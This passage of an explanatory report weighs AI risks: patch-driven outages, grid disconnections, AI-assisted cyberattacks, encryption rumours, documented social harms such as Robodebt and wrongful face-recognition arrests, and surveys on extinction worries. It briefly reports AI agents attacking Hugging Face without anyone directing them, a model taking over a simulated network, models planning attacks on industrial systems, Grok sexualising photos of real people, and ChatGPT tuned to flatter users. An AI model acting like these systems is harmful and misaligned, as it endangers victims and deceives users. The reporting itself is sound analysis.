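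Politicians and security experts then offered an explanation that did involve AI. They said AI tools had become so good at finding software flaws that companies were rushing out patches to fix them, and the patches were breaking things. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a claim by three unnamed sources that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told Congress this in private. Her outlet had not verified the claim.

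Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that one fix in 1,000 causes an outage at a particular company, and that the fixes fail independently. With 170 fixes, the chance of at least one outage that month is 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰, or about 16 per cent. With 1,400 it is about 75 per cent, even though each fix is as reliable as before. The failure rate would probably also rise if companies skipped tests to save time. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), the security executive Yuval Itzchakov says that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing.

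But as investigators learned more about the largest outages, the evidence for this explanation weakened. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces its outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle traffic for its email service. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, said the defect came from a fix made specially for those servers. Microsoft had introduced the fix gradually over several weeks from July, and it had then run for more than three months without trouble. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft also ruled out the use of AI tools as a cause.

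On 12 November, about 14 per cent of the gateway capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had to do about 16 per cent more work. Microsoft's automatic systems had also moved traffic from Teams, its video-calling service, onto the same gateways, and North America then reached its busiest time of day. When the defect made some servers stop responding, the system passed their work to others, which also stopped. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the North American gateway servers were unresponsive.

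Microsoft's tests had missed the problem because they used older machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer ones. CrowdStrike's 2024 update got through testing for a similar reason, because every test left out the condition that caused the failure.

The flight stoppage doesn't fit the patching theory very well either. In MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames a misconfigured router. Somebody may have made the error while rushing a security change, but Duffy doesn't say so.

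The theory may still be right about the banks or the NSA. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected that multiple patches had caused the NSA's outage, Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. The mechanism is plausible, but so far no case has been confirmed. Companies could also reduce the risk by choosing what to patch first. Of about 100,000 flaws that researchers had made public by mid-November 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4 per cent. However, nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will use.

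### Data centres that disappear from the grid

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia led about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand to disconnect at almost the same moment, although the utility had not cut anyone off. The lost demand was roughly the average electricity use of 1.2 million American homes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules, explained the event in an incident review in January 2025.

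The line's protective equipment repeatedly tried to restore it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres have batteries and generators to protect their computers from such dips. Some of their control systems count the disturbances and, after three within a minute, switch the data centre to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. This is a reasonable way to protect one building, but many data centres used similar settings, so they all disconnected from the grid together.

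A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment, so losing 1,500 megawatts of demand is like suddenly gaining 1,500 megawatts of unwanted generation. The frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. The event did not cause a blackout, but high voltage later brought down the grid in Spain and Portugal.

Data centres in Virginia run everything from online shopping to Amazon's cloud, so AI was not necessarily responsible for the demand there. But AI is likely to make such events larger, because companies are building enormous data centres to train and run AI models. Training can also make electricity use swing sharply within seconds, because thousands of chips working on the same job often calculate and then pause together. The larger the data centre, the harder these swings are for the rest of the grid to absorb.

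In September 2025 NERC issued an alert asking grid companies to improve how they study, test and operate connections to very large electricity users. A Texas law passed a few months earlier requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to prepare for operators to cut their supply in an emergency. Planned cuts are useful because operators know their size and timing, but they don't stop data centres from disconnecting unexpectedly. Preventing that requires data centres to stay connected through short voltage dips. Engineers know how to do this, so the danger has a clearer remedy than most in the debate about AI.

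### Attackers with better tools

On the evening of 26 November 2026, hackers attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. Staff took its online services offline as a precaution, and the services were still down on 1 December. Payments continued. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that the department brought in 600 extra people to answer phones.

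The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack. Martin (2026) points out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that he did not explain how. Downing Street made a weaker claim, that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI tools. Speed is some evidence of AI, but the ordinary automation that attackers have long used is also fast, and the government has not published enough evidence for anyone else to tell the two apart.

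There is better evidence for the general trend. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). In some of them, attackers connected AI models to standard hacking tools, creating systems that could plan a step, examine the result and try something else. These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that they used old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked. The agency thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malicious software will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks an organisation's computers or data until it pays.

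AI's effect is harder to see in the total number of attacks. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian-language article based on a Financial Times analysis. That is average growth of about 36 per cent a year. The company counted another 7,500 or so in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the full-year total would be 10,000, or 41 per cent more than in 2025, so growth has been only slightly faster than before. None of the cases that Orange's team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI.

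A total also gives an attack on a small shop the same weight as one on a water company, and tests suggest that AI can help with more serious attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had carried out a complete takeover of a simulated company network in some of its attempts, which no earlier model had done. No staff or security software defended the network, so the result is better evidence of the risk to poorly defended organisations than to well-defended ones.

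Many utilities are poorly defended. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) notes that they are often short of staff and money, and that installing upgrades can disrupt service. Industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might stop something important.

Sabin describes a test by the security company Frenos, which gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three produced complete plans in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered among the most advanced, succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't easily check this odd result, and the company sells protection against such attacks. Planning an attack is also much easier than successfully carrying one out on monitored equipment. Still, the strongest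 foreign model that anyone can download succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and its makers can't withdraw it if criminals misuse it.

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks that talk of AI acting entirely on its own can distract from attacks that are already happening. He describes the threat as less serious than people like to imagine but more serious than most realise. Safety researchers test AI models for the same hacking skills that worry Lee, so the contrast between science fiction and real infrastructure doesn't neatly separate them from their critics. An agent that can break into a water company for a criminal can also do so in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working for a criminal.

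Burnham connected the two worries himself. When he told MPs about the attack on the benefits department, he also read from a letter in which AISI warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. The TechCentral.ie columnist's view is also close to that of the safety researchers, because he thinks the danger comes from competent AI, whether or not it is conscious.

### Has AI broken encryption?

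A real break in widely used encryption would threaten almost every kind of infrastructure at once. Encryption keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Computers use it to check that an update comes from the company that made the software. An attacker who could forge that proof could pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

RSA, one of the most common encryption methods, works because multiplying numbers is much easier than reversing the process. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 and get 3,233, but getting from 3,233 back to 61 and 53 takes some trial and error. In 2048-bit RSA, the number to be split has about 617 digits. Splitting it would take many trillions of years, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to speed up some calculations, could do it much faster.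 Nobody has built one, but governments are preparing by moving to "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different mathematical problems.

Over the Thanksgiving weekend of November 2026, rumours spread online that Anthropic's AI had broken an important form of encryption. Elon Musk added that he had heard "from a few people" that a leading laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA. Anthropic's share price rose 15 per cent amid the rumours, which is consistent with some critics' view that alarm is good for business. But on 30 November the company said its AI had found a theoretical weakness in a specialised post-quantum method, with no practical consequences for today's security. Gongora explains in *Digital security* that exploiting the weakness would still require an extraordinarily powerful quantum computer.

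Two days later, the government added to the confusion when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about "recent discoveries" by AI companies that affected some encryption already in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026) notes that they did not name the methods involved. But the NSA separately called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

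In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, the security researcher Steve Povolny argues that the two statements address different questions. The joint one concerns what attackers can do now. The NSA is also worried about spies who copy encrypted data today, hoping to read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule for this problem is that some data will be exposed if the number of years it must stay secret, plus the number of years needed to replace its encryption, is greater than the number of years until somebody can break the old method. For instance, if medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs five years to upgrade, a break in 15 years' time would come ten years too soon.

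This is a good reason to upgrade whether or not AI has discovered anything. Awkwardly, Anthropic's published result concerns the newer kind of encryption that everyone is supposed to adopt. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* nevertheless lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that support the move. Researchers already know how a quantum computer would defeat RSA, so a theoretical weakness in one family of post-quantum methods does not make RSA the safer choice.

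Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, takes the most alarming view. He said AI companies had briefed him on the discoveries, wrote "This is no longer a drill", and advised people to assume that anything using RSA was affected. He may know more than the public does, but he gave no details, and his company sells security services. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* cites a group of independent cryptographers who consider the threats largely hypothetical for now. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, also reports that experts have seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. This is the position as of early December 2026, but outsiders cannot judge discoveries that the companies and the government have kept secret.

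### What AI can do for the defenders

The AI tools that add to the flood of patches are also finding flaws that people had missed. In August 2026 American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to search PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, and some of the flaws they found had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. Neuberger, now a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a strong interest in the industry, thinks AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders. Her argument is reasonable in the long run, since a fixed flaw can't be used again, but it depends on organisations installing the fix before attackers find the flaw.

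AI could also help grid operators anticipate failures. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) describes a model from Argonne and other American national laboratories that did grid calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. A grid with 10,000 important parts has nearly 50 million pairs of parts that could fail together. If a utility needs five minutes to check what happens when each part fails on its own, it would need about 17 days to check every pair, and by then the results would be useless. At 4,000 times the speed, it would need about six minutes. The laboratories have shown this speed only in demonstration projects, and the results would also have to be accurate to be useful.

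A related project at Sandia National Laboratories is meant to spot cyberattacks on energy systems. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* reports that it detects and locates threats with 95 per cent accuracy. Even so, most of its alarms could be false if attacks are rare. On a network where one event in 10,000 is an attack, a million events would include 100 attacks. A system that catches 95 per cent of attacks and correctly ignores 95 per cent of harmless events would catch 95 of them, but it would also raise about 50,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 527 would be a real attack, and operators might soon start ignoring the alarms.

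Sandia's system may do much better than this, since the reported figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. Utilities would need both numbers before relying on it. Sage Briscoe, who runs the Department of Energy programme behind the project, says utilities should also check whether new software gives attackers another way into the network.

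## Which social harms do critics put first, and how well are they documented?

The worst infrastructure failures people fear from AI are still forecasts, but governments have already compensated people harmed by automated systems. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender begin their list of present harms with wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography (realistic fake sexual images). They add discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages.

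Joy Buolamwini calls people harmed by AI systems "excoded." In an interview with Syed (2023), *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, she complains that most discussion of AI regulation leaves out redress, or what governments and companies owe people after something goes wrong.

### The argument from justice and power

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) turns such complaints into an argument about justice and power. Companies that make money from AI have a conflict of interest when they lead public discussion of its ethics. The industry's staff are also mostly men, many of them white and from rich countries, and may not notice problems that mainly affect other people. In a shorter version, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues want critics to start with the power of technology companies and to work with communities that AI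 has harmed.

On this view, counting victims is only part of ethics. A government that wrongly accuses a mother of fraud owes her an apology and her money back, whatever might happen to everyone else in ten years. She also has a claim against a specific party that can pay it.

A conflict of interest is a good reason to check what executives say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Jecker and colleagues also argue that if AI wiped out humanity, it would not wrong the people who never came to exist as a result. That is a reply to philosophers who want to protect future generations, but not to Jacob Coxon, who was worried about people alive now. A disaster that killed everybody would also kill the poor. Jecker and colleagues ask readers to take the possibility of extinction seriously alongside present harms.

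They also cite a poll of 1,600 scientists by the journal *Nature*, in which 58 per cent said that AI tools could entrench bias in data and 55 per cent that they could make fraud easier. But *Nature* asked about the use of AI in research, so we can infer little from the answers about how those scientists rank bias against extinction. Official inquiries provide much better evidence of harm than opinion polls, and two of the most thorough concern welfare benefits.

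### The Dutch parents

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as fraudsters and ordered them to pay back their childcare allowance. Many never recovered financially.

From April 2013 to July 2020, the Dutch tax authority used machine learning to help decide whom to inspect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that scored each application for how likely it was to contain errors. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) relays Dutch press reports that the model gave high scores to parents on low incomes, while well-off parents were not inspected. It also flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. A civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand, but Amnesty International found that the reviewer was not told why the score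 was high.

Amnesty calls the result a "discriminatory loop", because the model adjusted itself based on experience. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 parents, and 5 per cent of each group make a mistake on the form. Officials check 20 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, so they find about 100 mistakes in the first and 25 in the second. A model that learned from those totals, without allowing for the number of checks, would rate the first group four times as risky, even though both groups make mistakes at the same rate. Officials would then check that group even more.

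The score only affected whom officials inspected. Dutch law and policy determined what happened next, and for years a parent who left even a small part of her share of the childcare costs unpaid could have to repay the whole year's allowance. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) held 40 public hearings and concluded that the law no longer distinguished between fraud and mistakes. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. Budget cuts had left agencies short of money, and the prospect of recovering payments gave them a reason to look for fraud where there was none. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) adds that people who struggled with the forms had less help, partly because services had moved online.

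Scrapping the model would therefore have changed which parents got into trouble, but not the rules that ruined them. Most of the inquiry's remedies have nothing to do with software. It recommended testing laws against the constitution, improving legal aid and giving people a right to personal contact with officials. It also asked for a bigger budget for the data protection authority and safeguards against the misuse of data. The committee warned that without such changes the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

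### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no machine learning. It checked for benefit overpayments by comparing the income people had reported to the welfare department with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. The law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, but employers often gave the tax office only a yearly total. When nobody supplied better figures, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

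Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The system spreads her A$26,000 income over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each one, including those when she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each fortnight she claimed. Although she owes nothing, it bills her for A$5,850 plus a 10 per cent penalty, a total of A$6,435.

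The department had compared the same kinds of records for years, but it had treated a mismatch as a reason to look into the case. Each year, staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme. With automation, the government planned 866,857 reviews over three financial years, which would have taken staff about 43 years at the old rate. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the aim was to do as many reviews in a week as the department usually did in a year.

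People had to go online and prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. In trials, only about 40 per cent of people got in touch. The department went ahead anyway, although it should have known that non-responses would lead to false debts.

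Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to the cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said how officials assessed income would not change.

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and that total redress is about A$2.4 billion. Of that, A$1.76 billion is debts that the government cancelled or refunded. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimates that the government pursued about 381,000 people for almost A$752 million, so more than half of the A$1.76 billion was probably money that victims had never paid. Compensation adds A$587 million, or about A$1,300 a person, including A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025, subject to a court's approval.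 TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports the inquiry's finding that the scheme caused at least three known suicides.

### Is the problem AI or automation?

Australia's Robodebt scheme is among the best-documented social harms. The government conceded in court that it had acted unlawfully, and a royal commission heard 115 witnesses. But the error did not require AI, since a clerk could have made it by hand, though more slowly. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the software as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its instructions. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee also points out that governments were automating decisions before they had AI.

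Robodebt is therefore excellent evidence that automated systems can do harm, but not that AI is dangerous. Hanna and Bender are careful to cover both, asking policymakers to study the harm done by AI and also the harm that comes from "delegating authority to automated systems". Robodebt also supports what critics say about power, because nobody lost control of the system. It did roughly what its designers had asked, and ministers and officials could have stopped it at any time in those four years.

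Machine learning can make this kind of failure harder to challenge. The woman in the example could prove the averaging wrong with a few payslips, if she still had them, but a Dutch parent had no such way to challenge a risk score that even the civil servant reviewing it did not understand. The royal commission worried that more sophisticated systems could do greater damage because they work fast, operate on a large scale, and make the source of a failure hard to find.

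On the other side, Anton van den Hengel, a computer scientist, told the Senate inquiry that people are biased too, and that a machine's bias is easier to measure. Amazon's experimental recruitment tool had learned mostly from men's CVs and marked women down for technical jobs. A company can at least find this kind of bias by testing, whereas a human manager may never admit to it. But an Australian research centre on automated decisions replied that controlling bias in a system's output had not yet proved effective, even at the largest technology companies.

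The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended remedies that apply with or without AI. It said the government should tell people when it uses automated decisions, explain in plain language how they work, and give people a clear way to ask for a review. The government should also publish the rules and algorithms so that outside experts can examine them, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them. A right of review would have helped the Dutch parents little without judges willing to overturn harsh decisions.

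### Arresting the wrong person

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, in front of his two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. State police had run a poor-quality security camera image through face-recognition software, which suggested his old driving licence photo as a match. Detroit officers put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he had nothing to do with.

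Even very accurate software can do this when it searches a large enough collection of photos. If it wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search through 10 million photos would produce about ten false matches. If the thief's photo isn't in the collection, every match is false. A line-up does little to correct the error, because the software has already found somebody who looks like the thief, and a witness who picks him is mostly confirming the resemblance.

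The five false-arrest victims Buolamwini names in the interview are all Black. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and had contractions in her cell. Five selected cases can't establish how often false arrests happen to different groups. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's well-known 2018 study can't either, because it tested how well software could tell men from women. Better evidence comes from a 2019 test of face-matching software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

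By January 2025 The Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always reveal that they used the software, but nobody has a reliable estimate. Mistaken witnesses were sending innocent people to prison long before face recognition, but the technology adds a way for suspicion to fall on people with no connection to the crime or the place, only because their photo is in a database.

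Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 for $300,000. It also agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone or hold a line-up based on a match alone. This is a sensible remedy because it doesn't depend on the software getting better.

### Fake sexual images

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok often produced pictures of the women in bikinis or transparent clothing and posted them publicly. Some of the pictures appeared to show children.

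The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its broad definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, and it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. The total is therefore uncertain, but anyone on X could see that the practice was widespread. By mid-January, X had restricted the feature and said it would stop Grok from sexualising pictures of real people. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation, and the European Commission opened its own later that month.

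People could fake such pictures before AI, but each one took some skill and a good deal of time. With Grok, a user only had to write one sentence. The main effect of AI here is to make an old form of abuse so quick and easy that a schoolboy can do it to everyone in his class.

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove sexual images within 48 hours when the person shown reports that they did not consent. This should help someone trying to remove one picture. But if the estimate for Grok is right, Grok was producing more than half a million sexualised images every 48 hours, and each victim would have to find hers before she could report them. Stopping the software from making the images would protect people much better, and only the company can do that.

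### Chatbots and suicide

The evidence is much less settled when a death follows long conversations with a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that it had negligently designed a dangerous product and offered it to children.

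In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026 the company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury will decide what happened.

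The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still continue a harmful conversation. Families and other users filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI that November. The allegations are serious and often supported by chat records, but those records don't show what the users would have done without the chatbot.

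OpenAI's figures give some idea of how many people might be at risk. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in crisis anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some and harmed others.

An experiment by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came somewhat closer to testing the effect. They followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation and let them decide how long to talk, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people talked more.

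People have always been able to find bad company, online and elsewhere, but a chatbot is available in private all night and tends to agree with its user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. This happened partly because the company had trained the model to earn approving clicks from users. Safety researchers would call that misalignment, so this harm concerns them as well as the critics.

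Two measures to protect chatbot users don't depend on establishing what caused a particular death. California now requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation of the law can sue. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations in November 2025.

### Young people looking for work

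Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University use American payroll records to track workers in jobs that AI can partly do, such as programming and customer service. In August 2026 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers, up from 13 per cent in the first version of their study a year earlier. They do not see widespread displacement of workers in general.

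A 19 per cent gap can arise even if fewer than 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. If two occupations each employ 100 of them, and the less exposed one grows to 110 while the other shrinks to 89, the gap is 19 per cent, because 89 is 81 per cent of 110. Only 11 jobs have gone. Many of the people affected may be graduates whom nobody hired, so they have no dismissal to point to and nobody to sue.

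Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back. The Stanford team tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same company, and in the first version of their paper the gap remained when they left out technology firms. This makes interest rates a less convincing explanation, but other differences between the jobs could still explain the gap.

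Other researchers have found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects of more than one or two per cent. A group at Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. Both studies are older than the latest Stanford figures, and both looked at broad groups of workers, so they could easily miss a problem that mostly affects people in their first job.

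Training schemes and wage subsidies for beginners would help whatever the cause, though governments would have to pay for them without knowing how much of the problem AI had created. Buolamwini raised a related worry in 2023, when she asked how people would become experts if machines took over the dull work beginners learn from. If she is right, employers that save money on junior staff now will be short of senior staff in ten years, a shortage that today's payroll records can't measure.

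## Does talk of extinction dominate the debate and crowd out other problems?

Many critics think that present harms would get more attention if people talked less about extinction. Researchers can measure how much of the debate is about extinction, but it is harder to find out how much attention or money this takes from other problems. Newspapers could cover extinction heavily without other problems losing anything, and those problems could lose funding to it even if it got little coverage.

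### What worries AI researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk. The team included Jack Stilgoe, who makes the milder version of the distraction argument.

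The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI to a popular research website since 2020. Of these, 4,260 gave usable replies, and 3,718 described their biggest worry in their own words. The team read those descriptions and sorted them into 51 categories, putting some in two or three. These are some of the results:

| Biggest worry | Share of answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
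| Misuse | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Jobs | 7.1 |
| Hype | 5.1 |
| Bias | 4.5 |
| Privacy | 4.0 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Security | 1.2 |

Existential risk came sixteenth, but no single worry dominated. Bias, the subject Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini are best known for, was only about one percentage point ahead. The question also asked for just one worry, so a person who named jobs might have been almost as worried about extinction but had no way to say so.

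The ranking depends on how the team defined its categories. "Advanced AI" accounted for another 2 per cent of answers and human disempowerment for 1 per cent. Adding these and alignment to existential risk gives 10.4 per cent, about the same as malicious use, although the true figure is lower if some answers fell into more than one of the four categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that more people worried about controlling advanced AI than about extinction. She also found that few of those who feared misuse specified what kind, so they could have meant a faked video or an engineered virus.

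Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (about 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't think so).

A 2023 survey seems to contradict this one. AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median answer put the chance of human extinction, or of something similarly severe and permanent, at 5 per cent. The median was the same among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject before.

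Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the point of view of people who already fear extinction.

Both results can be true. Somebody who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance thinks it probably won't happen, and may well worry more about the misinformation she sees every day. UCL's question is better for finding out whether extinction dominates researchers' thinking, because it didn't suggest the idea to them, but it can't show how many of them think the danger is real.

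AI Impacts also criticises UCL's response rate. UCL puts the rate at 7.6 per cent, but that includes everybody who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final results are about 4 per cent of those invited. AI Impacts, which paid people to take part, got 15 per cent. Both rates are so low that the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Both surveys also took place well before the break-ins of 2026.

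### What the newspapers covered

Public debate may differ considerably from researchers' views. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found 16,312 English-language news articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, that described at least one harmful effect. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarised these effects and sorted them into categories, and an article could belong to several.

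Social harms, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles. Legal problems, including privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 per cent. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent, or about 1,180 articles, and the environment in 1.9 per cent.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that right-leaning outlets covered existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8 per cent). This coverage was most common in Europe and the Middle East and least common in Africa. The mix of AI risks in the news also varied by country, so critics in different places may get different impressions from their newspapers.

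These figures are rough. Allaham and his co-authors compared GPT-4o's sorting with their own on a sample of 1,060 harms and found that it had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from reading almost three quarters of the articles they wanted. Counting articles also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story.

An average over 34 months can also hide a few weeks in which one subject dominated the news. *Nature* published its complaint in June 2023, a few weeks after the statement on extinction, so its editors may have described that spring accurately. Extinction drew similar attention in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned. There seems to be no comparable count of news coverage since then. Up to late 2024, extinction was a fairly small part of the news about AI, though it sometimes briefly got a great deal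 of attention.

Neither study is much use for judging how much coverage infrastructure gets. The news researchers identified disruption of services as a risk, but they reported figures only for the six broad groups that GPT-4o could recognise well enough, and none of those included it. The UCL study had no category for power cuts or computer outages. Critics who want more attention for fragile infrastructure may therefore have a better case than those who think newspapers ignore discrimination. But infrastructure competes for attention with every other worry about AI, and most of those got more coverage than extinction.

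### What safety researchers write about

O'Donovan and colleagues accuse the field of AI safety of putting speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones. But *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, found that peer-reviewed safety papers covered a wide range of risks from AI systems at every stage of their development and use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this challenges the idea that the field is mainly about extinction.

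The review's conclusion applies best to academic journals and conferences. They suggest that future reviews include more unreviewed papers, technical reports and online forums, where safety researchers have many of their arguments about rogue AI. The review therefore probably understates how much people in the field write about rogue AI.

All 81 papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed dealt with existential risk, but they had searched for papers on that topic, so their collection can't show how common such papers are.

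### The distraction argument

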